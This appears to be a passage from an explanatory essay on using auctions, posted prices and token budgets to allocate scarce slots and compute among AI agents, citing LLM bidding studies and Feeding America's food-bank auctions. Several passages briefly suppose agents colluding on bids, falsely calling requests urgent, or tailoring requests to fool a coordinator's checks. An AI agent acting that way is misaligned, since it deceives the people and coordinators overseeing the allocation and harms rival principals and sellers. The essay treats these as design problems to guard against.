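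The winner's $9 payment is a transfer, like a fee for each request, so it isn't wasted. The shop gains $9 and the winner gains $1. The total is the slot's full $10 value, minus the ten cents the agents spend sending bids. The shop shouldn't divide the money among the bidders, because the $9 agent could then bid $9.99 to increase its own refund.

### Several slots, and things an agent needs together

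If the shop has three identical appointments, the three highest bidders win and each pays $7, the highest losing bid. Honest bidding is still best if every agent wants only one appointment. It would no longer be best if each winner paid the next bid below its own, because the $10 agent could bid $7.50 and pay $7 instead of $9.

Honest bidding can also stop being an agent's best strategy when it wants more than one unit. Suppose two hours of compute are for sale. Agent A values its first hour at $10 and its second at $8, while B would pay $6 for one hour and C would pay $3. If A bids honestly, it wins both hours at B's price of $6 each and gains $6. If A hides its interest in the second hour, A and B win one each at C's price of $3, and A gains $7. The second hour then goes to B, which values it less than A does.

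The operator can restore honest bidding by charging each winner the value that the others lose because it takes part, a rule called Vickrey–Clarke–Groves pricing. Without A, the two hours would have gone to B and C, which value them at $9 in total. A therefore pays $9 for both hours and comes out $9 ahead. If it bid for only one, it would displace only C, pay $3 and come out $7 ahead. For a single slot, this rule is the same as the second-price auction.

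Bidding is harder when an agent needs two things at once. Suppose agent A needs an hour on a server and a licence for a software tool during the same hour. Together they are worth $10 to A, but either one alone is useless. B wants only the server hour and values it at $6, and C wants only the licence and values it at $3. If the operator sells them in separate auctions and A bids $5 on each, A loses the server to B and pays $3 for a licence it can't use. A could have won both by bidding $6.50 and $3.50, but it had no way of knowing that.

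The operator could let A bid $10 for the pair. It would compare A's $10 with the $9 that B and C offer together, and sell both items to A for $9. But the number of possible packages doubles with each added item, so 20 items can form more than a million packages. No known method quickly finds the best combination of bids in every case, though ordinary software can handle small markets.

Package bids also create a new way to cheat. If B and C both raise their bids to $10, their combined $20 beats A's $10. Each then pays nothing, because the other's bid alone would have matched A's. The seller earns nothing, and the agent that values the items most gets none of them.

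### Posted prices and paid service tiers

A seller can post a price instead of running an auction. The agent then knows the cost in advance and doesn't have to wait for a bidding deadline, but the seller has to guess what people will pay. If the repair shop charges $8.50, the $10 and $9 agents both want the slot and the faster one gets it. If it charges $11, the slot stays empty.

AI providers sell faster or more reliable service at posted prices. OpenAI lets a customer choose a service level for each request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and *Flagship models* pages list these prices for text that the model produces:

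| Service level for GPT-6 Astra | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Batch or Flex | $25 |
| Standard | $50 |
| Fast | $100 |
| Ultrafast | $300 |

For the newer GPT-6.2 models, Ultrafast costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from March.

According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, Fast mode requests count towards a customer's rate limits like any other requests, so customers pay the premium for speed and can't send more requests. When performance is poor and a customer's traffic is growing too quickly, some of that customer's Fast requests may fall back to standard service at the standard price. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises speeds up to 2.5 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

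Other providers sell a place in the queue more directly. *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* (Loher and Harrirou, 2026) describes two service levels that Google added in April. Flex costs half the standard price but is slower and less reliable, while Priority costs extra and protects requests from interruption at busy times. Mistral's *Priority Tier* puts eligible requests ahead of standard traffic when load is high.

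According to Anthropic's *Service tiers*, the company no longer sells new reservations for its Priority Tier, which still puts requests from organisations that reserved capacity ahead of all others. Anthropic does discount work that can wait, charging half the standard rate for batches sent to Claude Mythos 5.1.

These prices don't rise when a queue gets longer, so they can't be used to identify the most urgent request the way an auction can. If every customer pays for priority at the same time, none of them moves ahead of the others.

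Selling faster model output can also intensify a race for something else, such as the repair slot. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens while deciding whether to book the slot would pay 10 cents for them at GPT-6 Astra's standard rate, 20 cents in Fast mode and 60 cents in Ultrafast. If the shop serves whoever comes first, an extra 50 cents is a small price for a much better chance at something worth $10. Once all ten agents have upgraded, none has an advantage over the others, and each has paid OpenAI 50 cents more.

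### How well do language models bid?

In Market-Bench, twenty models ran competing shops in runs of six periods each. Each model started with 22,500 in simulated money and bid for limited stock from one supplier, then set retail prices and wrote a slogan to attract customers. The supplier sold to the highest bidders at the prices they had bid, and a model that bid more than it could afford got nothing.

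Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589, while fourteen of the twenty models made less than 3,500. Profit depended heavily on getting stock. Qwen3 30B-A3B submitted no valid bids in any of ten runs, so it sold nothing. Agents that won early also had more money for later auctions.

Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, tested eleven newer models as sellers. In each round, a model competed with three simple programs by offering each of 24 customers a product and a price. The customers' tastes were hidden, and half of them changed partway through. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, earned 32 percent of what a seller who knew everything about the customers and the rival offers could have earned. That standard is demanding, but six of the eleven models, in their basic versions, also earned less than a statistical learning method from 1933.

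The models made two kinds of mistake: losing sales they could have won at a profit, and charging too little for sales they won. More reasoning reduced the lost sales but not the underpricing. GPT-5.4 earned $266 without reasoning and $1,936 with a lot of it. The profit it missed through lost sales fell from $7,703 to $1,570, while the amount it missed by underpricing rose from $3,054 to $5,058. A second-price rule would remove much of the underpricing, because the best rival offer would set the winner's price, but the model would still have to work out what customers wanted.

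In both tests, agents submitted sealed offers. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, instead let agents see and improve on each other's bids. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers could each trade one item per round for five rounds, and each agent knew only its own limit price. The ideal result was six trades a round at about $2. The team compared the agents with people who played a similar game in experiments economist Vernon Smith published in 1962.

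| Traders | Share of possible gains achieved, round 1 | Share of possible gains achieved, round 5 | Spread of prices around $2, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 28.1% |
| People | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

The agents mostly improved their offers one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 usually waited to trade until the gap between buying and selling offers had almost closed. As a result, many rounds ended before profitable trades could happen. Longer rounds might have produced more trades. A sealed auction for the repair slot would avoid this delay because each agent would submit only one bid.

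None of these experiments tested a second-price auction for a single slot, where the best bid is what the slot is worth to the agent's principal. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The results are therefore more useful for deciding which auctions to avoid than for predicting how today's agents would bid in a simple one.

### Money, mistakes and collusion

An auction measures how much bidders will pay, which depends on wealth as well as need. A delivery driver who will lose a week's work without a repair may be able to spare only $10, while a richer customer might pay $40 to avoid rescheduling. The auction would give the repair slot to the richer customer. Differences in wealth matter less when the bidders are teams spending one company's money. A public office has good reason not to auction its appointments for cash.

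Agents may also misjudge what their principals want. Suppose a slot in a second-price auction is worth $6 to a principal, but its agent bids $9.50 against a best rival bid of $9. The agent wins and pays $9, so the principal loses $3. The principal can prevent this by telling the agent the most it would pay for the slot. But principals won't state every value in advance when agents bid on packages or make hundreds of small purchases. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest that higher bids may need the user's approval, which would limit the largest mistakes.

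The second-price rule is especially vulnerable to collusion. Suppose the ten agents agree that the one with the highest value will bid $10 and the others will bid nothing. The winner then gets the slot for free and can share the saving with the others. The $9 agent gains nothing by breaking the agreement, because it would have to bid more than $10 to win. If the winner had to pay its own bid, it would have to bid low to save money, and any of the others could then outbid it. A minimum price limits the seller's loss under either rule, but it leaves the slot empty if nobody will pay that much.

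Detecting collusion among AI agents may be difficult. Some researchers treat high prices and one-cent price cuts as signs of it. Struski and colleagues warn against this. Their agents produced similar patterns, apparently because they were slow to settle and copied each other's offers.

The seller may also profit from scarcity. Suppose ten agents value an appointment at $10, $9 and so on down to $1. Selling *k* appointments at the highest losing bid brings in *k* × (10 − *k*) dollars, so a shop with eight free appointments would earn $16 by selling them all and $25 by pretending to have only five. The three hidden appointments would have been worth a total of $12 to customers. Competition from other shops or a published calendar would limit this. A provider that sells priority has a similar conflict of interest, since customers have less reason to pay for priority when standard service is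 fast.

### The food banks' currency

One way to keep wealth from influencing an auction is to have agents bid in a currency they can't spend on anything else. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks in the United States, has run auctions this way since 2005.

Before that, Feeding America offered each truckload to the food bank at the top of a queue. According to *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast 2017), a food bank's place in the queue depended on how many poor people it served and how much food it had already received from Feeding America. But food banks got about three-quarters of their food elsewhere, and the charity didn't know what they had. It offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Each food bank had four to six hours to answer, during which nobody else could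 take the load.

Prendergast, an economist, helped design the replacement. Food banks now bid in "shares", which they can't exchange for money. The charity allocates shares according to local need, so food banks in poorer areas get more. Bidding closes twice a day, and every load appears online at least two hours beforehand. Because bids are sealed, a large food bank can't gain by having somebody watch the screen until the last second.

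Every night, Feeding America redistributes the shares that food banks spent that day, so it gains nothing from high prices. If they spent 10,000 shares, a food bank with 1 percent of the total need would get 100 back. Smaller food banks can borrow shares without interest or bid jointly for part of a load. Food banks can also bid negative amounts, receiving shares for taking something nobody wants.

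Winners pay their own bids. Prendergast argued for a second-price auction, but most of the design group thought "you pay what you bid" was clearer.

The prices reflected preferences that the old queue had not captured. Between 2005 and 2011, a food bank could get about 49 pounds of fruit and vegetables for the price of one pound of cereal. In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) estimates that replacing the queue with bidding raised the value of the food by 21 percent, or $115 million a year. Small food banks received 72 percent more pounds per client than large ones.

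Bidding may explain only part of the benefit. The economist Altmann estimates an even larger benefit, equal to having 32.7 percent more food, but attributes most of it to offering many loads at once instead of one at a time. For AI agents, this suggests that announcing a day's free computing hours together could help even without an auction.

Goods can still be scarce when bidders use a special currency. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) describes a Missouri food bank's bids during a shortage of baby formula. The food bank won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares, but the formula went to New York for 40,000, more than the Missouri food bank's entire balance.

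### Would it work for AI agents?

Tomašev and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, propose something similar for AI agents. Every user would get the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agents would bid for computing power, data, tools and priority slots. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged such a division by an "envy test". Suppose two users start with 100 tokens each. One spends 60 on computing time and keeps 40, while the other spends all 100 on a priority slot. The division passes if neither user would prefer what the other ended up with.

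Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't make agents equally good at bidding. The shops in Market-Bench all started with the same money, but a standard measure of inequality tripled within six periods. Profits from earlier sales added to the gap, and a currency with regular refills would limit that effect. Using second-price auctions for single items would also make bidding skill matter less. Neither remedy would help people who have no agent, a problem Tomašev and colleagues also raise.

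The food banks' system also depends on conditions that some agent markets lack. Prendergast points out that food banks take part indefinitely and that a large supply arrives every day, so saving shares for tomorrow is worthwhile. Researchers who share a computing cluster are in a similar position. But if ten strangers wanted one repair slot and each had 100 tokens with no other use, all ten would bid 100, and the shop would have to draw lots.

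The operator must also prevent people from opening extra accounts to collect more tokens, and from selling tokens for cash. Otherwise, the richest principals could buy the tokens they bid with.

### What stops an agent from calling everything urgent?

A coordinator could ask each agent how important its request is instead of taking bids. This works well when the answers are honest, as they were in the computing-budget experiment with Nadia and Omar. But if competing agents all call their requests urgent, the answers don't help the coordinator rank them.

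A coordinator can check some claims. If Nadia's agent says her tests will decide a product launch, the coordinator can look for the launch in the company calendar, and her manager can penalise a false claim afterwards. Checking how badly a stranger wants a repair is much harder. An agent that learns which evidence the coordinator looks for may also write its requests to match.

The coordinator can instead ask each agent only which appointments it prefers. It could then draw the agents in random order and give each one its favourite among the remaining appointments. An agent gains nothing by misreporting its preferences, since they don't affect its place in the draw. This method suits ten customers choosing among ten different times, but when there is only one slot, it doesn't show who needs it most.

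To learn that, the coordinator has to make researchers give something up when they claim urgency. Each researcher could receive 100 points a week to attach to jobs. The coordinator would choose the set of jobs that fits the budget and has the most points in total, then deduct points for each winning job based on the jobs it displaced. Omar could still put his routine checks ahead of Nadia's tests tonight, but he would have fewer points for the rest of the week. The coordinator could also handle jobs that need several resources at once, so agents would not have to guess how to bid in separate auctions.

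Points show which of a researcher's own jobs matter most to that researcher, but not whose work matters most to the company. If Nadia's launch is worth more than everything Omar plans to do that month, a manager would have to give her more points. The manager still has to judge importance, but can do so once a month instead of relying on what each agent says about every job.
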